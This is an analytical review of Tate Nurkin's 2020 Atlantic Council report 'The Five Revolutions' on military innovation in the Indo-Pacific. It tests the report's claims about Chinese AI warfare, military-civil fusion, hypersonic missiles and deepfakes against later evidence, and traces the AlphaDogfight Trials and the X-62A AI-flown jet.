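# "The Five Revolutions": Tate Nurkin's Atlantic Council Report on Defense Innovation in the Indo-Pacific

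## What the report argues and how it sorts military technology

*The Five Revolutions*, by Tate Nurkin, is a report on how armed forces in the Indo-Pacific are adopting new technology, including AI and autonomous machines. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, released it on November 30, 2020. It focuses mainly on China and the four countries of the Quad, the security dialogue of the United States, Australia, Japan and India. Nurkin argues that the region has become a center of gravity for military innovation, and that the clearest way to follow events there is to ask what effect an armed force wants before asking which technology it is buying. His Five Revolutions framework sorts these intended effects into five areas. In each, he writes, armed forces want a step-change, or revolution, in what they can do.

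Nurkin spent twelve years at Janes, a publisher of military reference works and intelligence, where he managed a consulting practice and, from 2013, headed a center for forecasting. In March 2018 he founded OTH Intelligence Group, a defense research firm. He wrote the report as a nonresident senior fellow of the Atlantic Council. He has nearly 25 years of experience designing wargames and scenario exercises, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' profile *Tate Nurkin*.

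Thales, the French maker of radars, satellites and other military electronics, funded the report. According to a notice at the front, neither the think tank nor its donors decide what the report concludes, and they may not agree with it. Alan Pellegrini, the chief executive of Thales North America, also sat on the Atlantic Council's board and helped to open the launch event, as Siegel (2021) recounts in *Foreseeing the future of warfare*. A company that sells to these armed forces stands to gain from the view that they all need more sensors and electronics. However, much of Nurkin's evidence for that demand comes from published government strategies, which readers can check, and he names no supplier in his recommendations.

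### Three pressures on the region's armed forces

Nurkin starts with the reasons for this investment, the largest of which is China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has been modernizing for nearly three decades and aims to be a world-class military by 2049. It has built weapons to keep enemy fleets and aircraft at a distance and plans to use AI in operations at every level. China's navy, coast guard, and militia of commercial vessels can together send large numbers of ships to a dispute at sea.

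China's neighbors have responded. In July 2020, Australia committed 575 billion Australian dollars to defense over ten years, including 270 billion for equipment and research. India had long avoided anything that looked like an anti-China alignment, but in November 2020, five months after violence on its border with China, it hosted a Malabar naval exercise that included Australia for the first time in thirteen years.

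Other dangers press on these states at the same time. Japan lies within reach of North Korea's missiles, India has a contested border with Pakistan as well as the one with China, and the coronavirus pandemic pushed disaster response up every defense ministry's list. Nurkin gives most room here to gray-zone action, meaning coercion by a state that stays below the level that would normally bring a military response. He borrows five categories of it from the defense company QinetiQ:

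- deniable attacks;
- information operations;
- the use of proxy forces;
- economic coercion;
- territorial encroachment.

QinetiQ gives China's island building in the South China Sea as its example of encroachment. Nurkin points out that one actor can fit several categories. When China's maritime militia shadows and intimidates foreign ships, it acts as a proxy force and arguably also engages in economic coercion.

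Gray-zone action shapes what armed forces buy. It is hard to detect and harder to attribute, so sensors become more valuable. Governments also need ways to restore the status quo without starting a war, which favors jammers, cyber tools and counter-drone weapons that disable targets without explosives. Some of the pressure falls on companies and households. Singapore's Total Defence policy, begun in 1984, now has six pillars, including digital and psychological defense.

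The remaining pressure is competition in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which Japan's defense ministry calls the "new domains". Modern forces navigate and communicate by satellite, run their command systems over computer networks, and find targets by radar. An opponent who can blind, hack or jam these systems can cripple a force without hitting any of its ships. In response, the United States set up its Space Force in 2019, India founded a defense space agency the same year, and Japan inaugurated a Space Operations Squadron in May 2020. India also shot down one of its own satellites, about 300 kilometers up, in March 2019.

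The three pressures combine with what Nurkin calls Fourth Industrial Revolution technologies (recent digital and related technologies such as AI, cloud computing and smart sensors). He argues that the result is a "blurring" of the lines between military domains, between military and civilian activity, and between peace and conflict. Thomas Withington, a specialist in electronic warfare (attacking, defending and exploiting the use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals), gave Nurkin an example. Forces increasingly use electronic attack to inject malicious code into an enemy's command network, so an operation that begins as jamming becomes hacking. Because civilians and militaries depend on the same satellites and networks, a government may struggle to tell whether an incident is military, which makes it harder to decide who should respond and how strongly.

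### From a list of technologies to intended effects

Blurring also makes military innovation harder to track. Nurkin surveyed government documents and press reports from the Quad countries and China and drew up a table of 19 technologies of common interest, including AI, hypersonic flight, quantum computing, additive manufacturing (3D printing), blockchain, and directed energy. In a 2017 essay for *Defence Future Technologies*, a collection from the Swiss defense procurement agency armasuisse, he had written that his center at Janes tracked over two dozen technologies.

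Nurkin finds such lists useful but vague because entries like "AI" or "advanced materials" cover whole families of techniques, and a single entry, such as unmanned systems, can serve many different missions. An analyst who sees unmanned systems on a country's list therefore learns little about what the country is preparing to do. States also differ in what they can afford to develop.

Nurkin instead sorts technologies by the effect they are meant to achieve. He thinks most modern militaries want much the same outcomes, whatever technologies they choose. Siegel reports that at the launch event Nurkin described the difference between the two approaches as one between outputs and inputs. For example, the Ocean of Things, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to scatter thousands of floating sensors across the sea. A list of technologies might put it under smart sensors, the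 Internet of Things or big-data analysis. Nurkin groups it with other efforts to see more and understand it faster, because the floats are meant to detect whatever passes, from aircraft to submarines.

### The five revolutions

That aim defines the area that Nurkin calls **perception, processing and cognition**. He explains it with the OODA loop, American colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions, in which a fighter observes, orients (makes sense of the observations), decides and acts, then starts again. Technologies in this area collect more information and process it faster, so that commanders can observe, orient and decide more quickly and with a better picture of events. Besides the Ocean of Things, Nurkin mentions software that Japan's forces want to use to identify radio images. He sees a particular need for speed in the Indo-Pacific, because fast missiles have taken away much of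 the reaction time that distance used to give island nations.

Nurkin titles this area "Toward Perfect Situational Awareness". In his armasuisse essay, he recalled that American planners of the 1990s and early 2000s had pursued perfect situational awareness as part of a "revolution in military affairs". The movement stalled in Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents got around it with improvised bombs. Nurkin does not explain in the 2020 report why the goal should be easier to reach this time, though the word "toward" implies only progress in that direction.

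**Human and machine performance** covers attributes of people and equipment such as endurance, protection, strength and the ability to recover from damage. It includes exoskeletons and training. For Virtual Pitch Black, a two-week exercise in June and July 2020, the Royal Australian Air Force joined previously separate simulators into one system dense enough to represent contested airspace. South Korea planned to field robots that imitate the movements of animals and insects as early as 2024.

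In **manufacturing, supply chains and logistics**, the goal is to build and repair equipment faster and more cheaply. American soldiers in South Korea used the US Army's first 3D printer in October 2018 to make an ignition switch for a Humvee. A unit that can print such a part doesn't have to wait for a shipment. Nurkin expects such methods to disrupt established suppliers. He also notes that the Quad countries want to develop weapons together, but Australia, Japan and India each want a self-sufficient defense industry. In August 2020 India announced a phased ban on imports of 101 kinds of military equipment.

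**Communication, navigation, targeting and strike** technologies serve the last stage of Boyd's loop, acting. Forces want to link more widely scattered units, find their way when satellite navigation fails, aim more precisely and strike from farther away. Nurkin's most prominent example is hypersonic missiles. A less familiar one is an Indian system in which a supersonic missile carries a torpedo toward a submarine beyond the torpedo's own range. DRDO, India's defense research organization, tested it in October 2020. The division of the loop is somewhat rough here, because forces also need communication at earlier stages, to get sensor data to the people who interpret it.

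**Cyber and information operations** cover attacks on networks, the manipulation of opinion, and defenses against both. Nurkin discusses AI-made disinformation at some length. He also cites the Indian Army's July 2020 order for personnel to delete 89 apps from their phones, including Facebook and 59 apps with Chinese links. Pakistani agents posing as women online had earlier persuaded soldiers to reveal secrets.

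Nurkin does not place performance, manufacturing or cyber operations on the OODA loop. The first two can be seen as supporting whoever is using the loop, and much of cyber and information warfare as an attempt to disrupt the other side's loop with false or missing information.

AI shows best what the sorting adds, since it appears once on the technology list and in all five areas of the framework.

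| Capability area | What AI does there | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, processing and cognition | Detects patterns and anomalies in intelligence data | Earlier warning and more time to respond |
| Human and machine performance | Tailors training and makes simulations more realistic | Better-prepared personnel |
| Manufacturing, supply chains and logistics | Predicts which parts will fail | Vehicles that stay in service longer |
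| Communication, navigation, targeting and strike | Coordinates drone swarms | Saturated air defenses |
| Cyber and information operations | Runs bots and fabricates images; also helps to detect fakes | Manipulated opinion, or protection from it |

Two countries that are both "investing in AI" could be buying technology from any of these rows. Maintenance software is very different from swarms, and it gives a country's neighbors different reasons to worry.

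Weapons do not always fit neatly into the table's categories. A drone swarm, for example, can both observe and strike. Nurkin (2018), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described swarms in which some drones carry surveillance equipment, some carry weapons or jammers, and some fly only to make enemy air defenses reveal themselves.

### What the framework can and cannot do

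Nurkin concedes that the boundaries between the areas "are not always clean". Human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems do one military task together, could count as perception or performance, and brain-machine interfaces could perhaps count as strike as well. Electronic warfare is split among three areas, with signal collection and analysis under perception, the protection of one's own equipment under performance, and jamming under strike. Anyone who tallied programs by area would have to count some of them twice or assign them to one area arbitrarily.

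Splitting electronic warfare across more than one heading is informative. Withington told Nurkin that the region's forces needed to move beyond protecting individual platforms, and that most had invested too little in the "back office" of signal analysis, data handling and training. He named Australia as an exception. A single heading would hide this underinvestment, because a country with many jammers but few analysts would look strong.

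Nurkin also never specifies how large an improvement must be to count as a step-change, which is harder to excuse. Maintenance software that keeps a few more trucks running therefore falls into the same category as software that transforms an army's logistics. The word "revolution" is part of the difficulty. Mitchell, writing on military networks, observes that only time can confirm a claim of revolution, and cites the strategist Colin Gray for the view that a revolution in military affairs is an interpretation of events. Jopp (2021), in *Tate Nurkin*, a German review, called the developments evolutionary. Michael Raska at least attaches dates, counting five successive waves of military innovation since the late 1980s, according to *The 4th Industrial Revolution Military-Civil Fusion and the Next RMA*. Nurkin's five areas all develop at once, and he doesn't say how to recognize when one of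 the revolutions has arrived.

Nurkin also offers no common measure for comparing countries. His evidence consists of strategy papers, weapons tests, parades, new military units and some budget figures, so an Australian spending plan can't be directly compared with a Chinese missile display. At the launch event, Rukmani Gupta, a security analyst on the panel, spoke of "a ten times differential" between China's investment and that of other countries in the region. Siegel records the remark in a discussion of communications technology and gives no source for the number.

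In his 2018 testimony, Nurkin used a scheme better suited to comparison. He divided the military rivalry between China and the United States into four contests: undersea warfare, missiles against missile defenses, space against counterspace, and the electromagnetic spectrum. Readers can ask who is ahead in each. For undersea warfare, he pointed to the gap between the number of American attack submarines and the number the navy would need, which he expected to test American control from the mid-2020s. The areas of the 2020 framework describe what each force wants without measuring it against an opponent, so they don't show who is winning.

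The framework helps analysts ask more disciplined questions about a new program, though it cannot rank countries or establish that a revolution has taken place. It groups projects that look unrelated on a technology list, such as floating sensors and image-recognition software, and separates uses of one technology that have little in common. It also draws attention to what else is needed to achieve an effect. Nurkin made this point at the launch, saying that new capabilities need parallel changes in organizational culture, procurement and operational concepts.

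The framework depends on knowing what a government intends, and governments are not always candid. Australia's 2020 Defence Strategic Update mentions China only nine times, mostly in connection with the United States, yet Nurkin has no doubt that China is its subject. He is probably right, but this is an inference. For the PLA, he relies heavily on foreign specialists' interpretations of Chinese writings. Two analysts using the framework could therefore classify the same Chinese program differently.

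The categories are also older than the report's regional argument. Nurkin devised the framework at Janes in 2016, with four revolutions, and first published it in the daily paper of Eurosatory, an arms fair near Paris. He presented versions of it to public and private audiences over the next four years, and added cyber and information operations in 2019 and 2020. Withington still used the older name in *Electronic Warfare Podcast 10*, introducing the new report as an application of Nurkin's "Four Revolutions" framework. So Nurkin did not derive his categories from China's rise or the other pressures in the region. Four of the five would apply equally well to Europe, but the pressures and examples are specific to the Indo-Pacific. The area he added last, cyber and information operations, is closest to the gray-zone action he describes there.

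## China: AI-enabled warfare, missiles and information operations

Much of Nurkin's case for the Indo-Pacific as a center of military innovation depends on four claims about China. In 2020 he wrote that the PLA was preparing for AI-enabled warfare, that it was drawing on civilian companies and laboratories for this, that it seemed to be ahead in hypersonic missiles, and that China was learning to shape opinion abroad. Some of these claims had stronger evidence than others, and they have held up unevenly since.

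### Intelligentized warfare and drone swarms

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three steps. Mechanization brought modern machinery, informatization connected it through networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. The goal is intelligentized warfare, in which AI supports tactics, operations and strategy. According to Nurkin, one reason the PLA is interested in AI is that commanders receive too much information, too quickly, to absorb.

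Nurkin relied on Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, for his account of PLA thinking. She wrote that PLA theorists wanted AI to reduce the burden on human decision-makers, and that some of them went much further. A former vice president of China's Academy of Military Sciences, He Fuchu, expected the human brain to become "a new combat space". Kania also described Chinese interest in "brain-machine fusion", which would link human and artificial intelligence.

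For hardware, Nurkin pointed to drone swarms. In October 2020 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) demonstrated a system that launched dozens of "suicide drones", which crash into their targets, from a truck and helicopters. He also mentioned that the drone maker Ziyan advertised "intelligent swarming". The CETC launch showed that many drones could get into the air together, but it did not show whether they could do harder things, such as dividing targets among themselves or carrying on when an enemy jams their radio links.

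The 2020 claim rested on theorists' writings, one demonstration and some marketing. Enough evidence now exists to examine separately what the PLA writes, what it tries to buy and what it can do.

PLA writers still predict AI-enabled warfare. In September 2025 the military author Chai Shan wrote in the PLA's newspaper that future air warfare is "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". The US Air Force research institute that translated the article saw it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", The Washington Times (2026) reported. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA newspaper have lately argued that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command. They cite Delta, Ukraine's software for sharing battlefield information. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for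 themselves.

Procurement is better evidence than doctrine, since somebody has to write a specification and find a budget. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found requests in every domain of warfare, among them:

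- software to predict social unrest from news and social media;
- sonar analysis to recognize submarines;
- tools to spot camouflaged soldiers;
- rapid translation of Ukrainian documents;
- a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over more than 200 miles.

The last item is closest to the swarms Nurkin describes. But Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so we can't tell from their study how many swarms the PLA is buying.

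Most of the requests look like trials. Budgets were small, deadlines often ran to only three to six months, and none of the documents concerned a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues could not establish which requests led to working products or which products reached troops. Their findings are also hard for outsiders to check. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual ones because the material is sensitive.

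Kania writes that the PLA wants AI to relieve officers who have too much to take in. Probasco and colleagues add that it also sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose judgment it doesn't fully trust. An army with that motive may want to use AI to keep decisions near the top rather than to speed them up at the front.

The PLA's capabilities are the hardest part to judge because most of the visible evidence comes from China's own displays. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the military parade of September 2025, which featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. In August 2026 the PLA released footage of soldiers training with drones and robot dogs, titled *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (China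 Military Online, 2026).

The clearest advance on the 2020 test is a system called Atlas. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that state television showed Atlas from start to finish in March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In September 2026, a CETC research institute wrote that China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. CETC sells this equipment, so it has reason to be optimistic, but the institute also warned against mistaking "hundreds of drones flying together" for combat effectiveness, which it said depends on qualities such as survivability and decision-making.

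No one has seen a Chinese drone swarm in combat, but the PLA has studied other countries' wars, especially the one in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war there into training, purchases and changes to force structure. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this effort the most systematic by any outside power, but says there are limits to what an army can learn from a war it isn't fighting.

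Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) focus on this doubt in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The title refers to the PLA's lack of combat experience, since China's last major war was with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago. They interviewed military operators from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. Three of the weaknesses they found are relevant to intelligentized warfare.

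One weakness is the PLA's command structure. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree or slow each other down in combat. The second weakness is in what Jones and colleagues call dynamic targeting, the ability to find, hit and assess unplanned targets. The third is corruption, which has produced defective equipment and falsified training records. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, adds from the same study that exercises are often scripted and that Chinese studies have dismissed some pilot training as "nanny-style".

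These weaknesses limit what AI can contribute. Better software may help a headquarters move faster through the observe and orient steps of Boyd's loop, but it won't help much if two people must agree on the decision or if falsified training records hide what a unit can do.

*Peace Disease* is deliberately one-sided, however, because Jones and colleagues wanted to balance a literature that dwells on Chinese strengths. They say that the PLA has improved almost across the board. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart 2026) warns against underestimating the PLA, citing hardened air bases and civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles. The Pentagon's December 2025 report also found continued progress toward the PLA's 2027 goals despite purges, according to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson 2026). *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk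 2026) explains that specialists still disagree about whether the PLA can carry out modern operations at all.

On balance, Nurkin was right about where the PLA was heading. The PLA has followed its writings with thousands of purchase requests and at least one complete swarm system. His sources gave him little basis for judging how well any of it would work, and that is still mostly unknown.

### Military-civil fusion

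Nurkin thought China's progress in swarms and missiles showed the importance of military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and know-how between the armed forces and civilian industry and researchers. The idea is old, but Nurkin wrote that it had become a bigger priority under Xi Jinping. He cited a US State Department fact sheet, a party communiqué of October 2020 and an interview with Jon Grevatt, none of which showed which companies were supplying the PLA. Grevatt, who covered the Asia-Pacific defense industry for Janes, expected China to push harder for military uses of commercial AI, quantum computing and new materials as other countries grew more wary of China.

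McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations. The researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more, which they sorted into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership.

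| Type of supplier | Value of contracts won | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

State firms received most of the money. CETC, the company behind the 2020 swarm test, won 90 contracts, more than any other state firm. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state enterprises or research institutions tied to the defense sector. But nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, compared with 423 for research institutions. These vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

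The similar success rates are striking because state firms have historically won the overwhelming majority of Chinese military contracts. But the rates are uncertain, since each notice lists only the three most competitive bids and so leaves out many losing bidders. McFaul and colleagues also rely on what companies publish about their own ownership to identify "nontraditional" vendors, and they expect that many of these vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

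The notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, a small fraction of a military budget worth several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified contracts, which may cover the most important work, are missing. McFaul and colleagues therefore treat the notices as a partial view, and they don't claim that the fusion policy caused the pattern. Private firms might have entered the market anyway as China's AI industry grew.

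With those limits, the contracts support a moderate version of Nurkin's claim. Civilian firms supply the PLA with AI, often in small pieces, while the old defense companies keep the largest contracts. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were open only to companies at least three years old, which excluded new start-ups, though some asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. Others were for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so the PLA also seeks civilian technology from abroad.

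Civil-military fusion may matter most for drones. In *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) write that China could probably use drones "on a scale unseen in human history" in a war over Taiwan. They credit the large civilian drone industry that the policy helped to build, and they think its factories would matter even more in a long war. Their forecast covers drone production but not the skill to coordinate a swarm.

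At the report's launch event, Rukmani Gupta described a tenfold gap in communications investment. That figure does not carry over easily to AI, where an earlier CSET study put the PLA's spending at roughly the level of the US military's. The AI gap could still be that wide for Japan, India or Australia, but the CSET contract data cover only China and can't show whether it is. Gupta also said that military-civil fusion "ensures" the PLA's access to civilian capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the contracts support.

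According to Siegel, Grevatt said that China still struggled to bring advanced propulsion into its fusion strategy, a serious gap because Western sanctions kept it from buying such technology abroad. The 2020 report lacks this qualification. AI contracts are not evidence for or against Grevatt's claim, since a strong civilian software industry does little to help a country build better engines. An engine test was among the evidence that Nurkin gave for China's lead in hypersonic missiles.

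### Hypersonic missiles

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight, which makes it hard to intercept. One of the two main kinds, the glide vehicle, rides up on a rocket, separates and glides to its target without an engine. The other, the hypersonic cruise missile, is powered, usually by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air passing through it faster than sound.

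Nurkin cited both kinds of hypersonic weapon in describing what he called a "perception" that China was ahead. China had paraded the DF-17, a glide vehicle on a ballistic missile, in October 2019. According to reports in spring 2020, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had run a scramjet on the ground for 600 seconds. Nurkin wrote that the American X-51A had set the previous record, 231 seconds, in 2013. He took both numbers from the *South China Morning Post*.

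The American number is about right, though official accounts differ. The US Air Force said the X-51A used up a 240-second supply of fuel, while Boeing, which built it, reported three and a half minutes (210 seconds) under scramjet power. The larger problem is that Nurkin labels the Chinese run a ground test but does not mention that the American one was a flight. A B-52 dropped the X-51A over the Pacific, a rocket accelerated it, and the scramjet then pushed it past five times the speed of sound on the fuel it carried.

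Running a scramjet for a long time is easier on a test stand than in flight. On a stand, the facility supplies the airstream and engineers can feed in fuel from outside, so the engine can run for as long as it withstands the heat. In flight, the size of the fuel tank limits the run, and the engine must also produce more thrust than drag while the vehicle stays under control. A 600-second ground run is good evidence of durable materials and cooling, but it doesn't show that China's scramjets were two and a half times better than America's or that China had a working missile to put one in.

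The DF-17, which doesn't use a scramjet, was the stronger evidence. Later Pentagon reports on China's military date its first deployment to 2020, the year Nurkin was writing. At the September 2025 parade, China also displayed the YJ-19 and the CJ-1000, which outside analysts believed were scramjet-powered cruise missiles. If they work as advertised, Chinese engineers have made good progress on at least one kind of advanced propulsion since Grevatt spoke. A parade can't confirm that they work, and China doesn't publish how many hypersonic missiles it has. Shugart wrote in August 2026 that China's missile forces as a whole were expanding rapidly.

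Hitting a ship also takes more than speed. An aircraft carrier can move several miles while a missile is in flight, so the PLA must find the ship, track it and relay its position in time. Nurkin noted that China's older anti-ship ballistic missiles, the DF-21D and DF-26B, were viable but probably still vulnerable. Among the PLA's AI requests, Probasco and colleagues found several for software that would combine data from different sensors to track ships. Jones and colleagues nevertheless expect the PLA to have serious difficulty with targets it has not planned for in advance, and Ma reports their finding that China's air force hits stationary targets far better than moving ones. That finding concerns aircraft rather than missile units, but both depend on current information about the target's location.

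### Discourse power, deepfakes and the Strategic Support Force

Chinese strategy also aims to shape what people believe. Nurkin used the term "discourse power" for a country's ability to set agendas and narratives internationally, and so to influence political order and values at home and abroad. He took the idea from Alicia Fawcett's 2020 study for the Atlantic Council, which described how China used both Chinese and Western social media to this end. China wants other countries to accept its position and adjust to it. Discourse power is broader than disinformation, because true stories and ordinary diplomacy can also serve that aim.

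Nurkin presented AI as a way to produce falsehoods cheaply. He wrote that deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that imitate real people) were still fairly easy to detect by eye in 2020, but that this was unlikely to last. He also quoted the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had called them "essentially undetectable" that January, and did not reconcile this with his own, more careful statement.

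Nurkin's forecast has held up. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found an overall accuracy of about 55 percent, which is not reliably better than guessing. Those deepfakes predate the generators of 2025 and 2026, so detection has probably become harder. Nurkin also said that the same technology would help to detect fakes, and armed forces do at least want it for that purpose.

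The PLA wants tools both to make deepfakes and to detect them. One request that Probasco and colleagues describe was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. Operators could then put faces from the library into other videos, or generate whole scenes with sound. Another request was for a detection module with four models and three sets of test data. Some of the systems were for use inside China, including portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. Other requests were unrelated to fake video, including one for a platform to simulate how information spreads through online social networks, so that operators could plan campaigns and predict their effect.

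Documented campaigns have often used simpler means than deepfakes. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to them, which made it look as if people were having a real discussion. One target was a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2025 Chinese authorities published the names and identity numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom they accused of "separatist" propaganda. Probasco and colleagues count this as an experiment in targeting people psychologically, and it used real information. Nurkin was right that fakes would become hard to spot, but easily produced text and stolen or leaked facts may matter just as much, and deepfake detectors don't help against either.

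The PLA created the Strategic Support Force in December 2015 and made it responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, as well as psychological operations. Nurkin cited the force as a sign that the PLA took a "holistic" view of these areas and treated them as one field. He compared it with a North Korean bureau that also combined jamming with hacking.

China disbanded the force in April 2024 and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces. The commission can still coordinate them, so the change does not mean that the PLA gave up on integration. But the organization that Nurkin cited as evidence lasted little more than eight years, and China's leaders evidently decided that these tasks did not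 belong under a single headquarters.

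## AI-flown and digitally designed aircraft in the United States and Australia

Nurkin opens his report with American and Australian aircraft. In May 2020 Boeing Australia showed a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet meant to fly beside crewed ones, and expected to fly it before the end of the year. In August an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. In September the US Air Force announced that it had designed, built and flown a prototype fighter within twelve months. Nurkin took these events as signs that new technology was moving from concept to operational use, sometimes faster than expected. All three led to funded programs, though each slowed at a different point.

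### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger program meant to build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams, the smallest a four-person firm, had less than a year to train their agents. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won. On August 20 (Nurkin gives the 18th, when the three-day final began), Heron's agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and won all five fights.

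The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Each fight put one simulated F-16 against another at close range. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, each agent received its own position, speed, attitude and fuel, along with the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health", all without sensor noise. It therefore never had to search for the other aircraft and could not lose sight of it. The agent could adjust its controls 50 times per second.

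Banger wore a virtual reality headset designed to show the same information, but had to read it from a display while flying. Aviation Week's *DARPA* adds that the pilot sat in a chair and did not feel the crushing forces that hard turns would cause in a real jet.

The aircraft fought only with guns, and the simulation did not model individual bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so it fell steadily from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. The cone is only about 17 feet wide at 500 feet and 105 feet wide at 3,000 feet, which favors whoever can point the nose most precisely. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

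The strongest agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An untrained agent rarely hits anything, so rewarding only hits teaches it little. Pope and colleagues, whose agent for Lockheed Martin finished second, used expert knowledge to add rewards for intermediate steps. They trained three specialist programs for different situations and a fourth to choose among them. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards can encourage unintended behavior. Their laboratory's agents began with easier tasks and then fought older copies of themselves.

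Heron's agent won mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks. US training rules forbid them because the aircraft could collide, so human pilots don't practice them much. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by maneuvering sharply up and down as well as sideways, but still lost.

The trial showed that software with exact information could fly and aim better than an expert in a close fight. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result was not unique to Heron. But the precise attacks that won depended on perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. The trial could not show whether an AI would find an enemy, use missiles at long range or work with other aircraft. Nurkin overstated the result when he called it a validation of "high-end autonomous systems". DARPA's program manager spoke of a "limited environment",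 and its officials said during the broadcast that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

### Flying with real sensors

The ACE program moved the software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In September 2023, the program flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a crewed one, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team went from installing its first AI agents to these fights in less than a year. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The pilots began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the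 jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights.

These flights showed that a machine-learning program could control a real fighter safely at close quarters, but the Air Force has kept secret whether it could win. The AI also received its opponent's position, which an enemy would not transmit. Both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions by data link, according to TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. The program manager, Ryan Hefron, said that this data was noisier than a simulator's, and the team learned a lot about how real flight differs from simulation.

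The Air Force was confident enough in its AI-controlled fighter jet to put its civilian head, Frank Kendall, in the cockpit in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed aircraft.

In April 2026, the X-62A began to find targets with its own sensor, an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. AI agents used the pod to steer the jet toward airborne targets and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. An intercept is easier than a dogfight partly because the target stays mostly ahead of the sensor, while in a dogfight it may pass overhead or end up behind. Radar comes next, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

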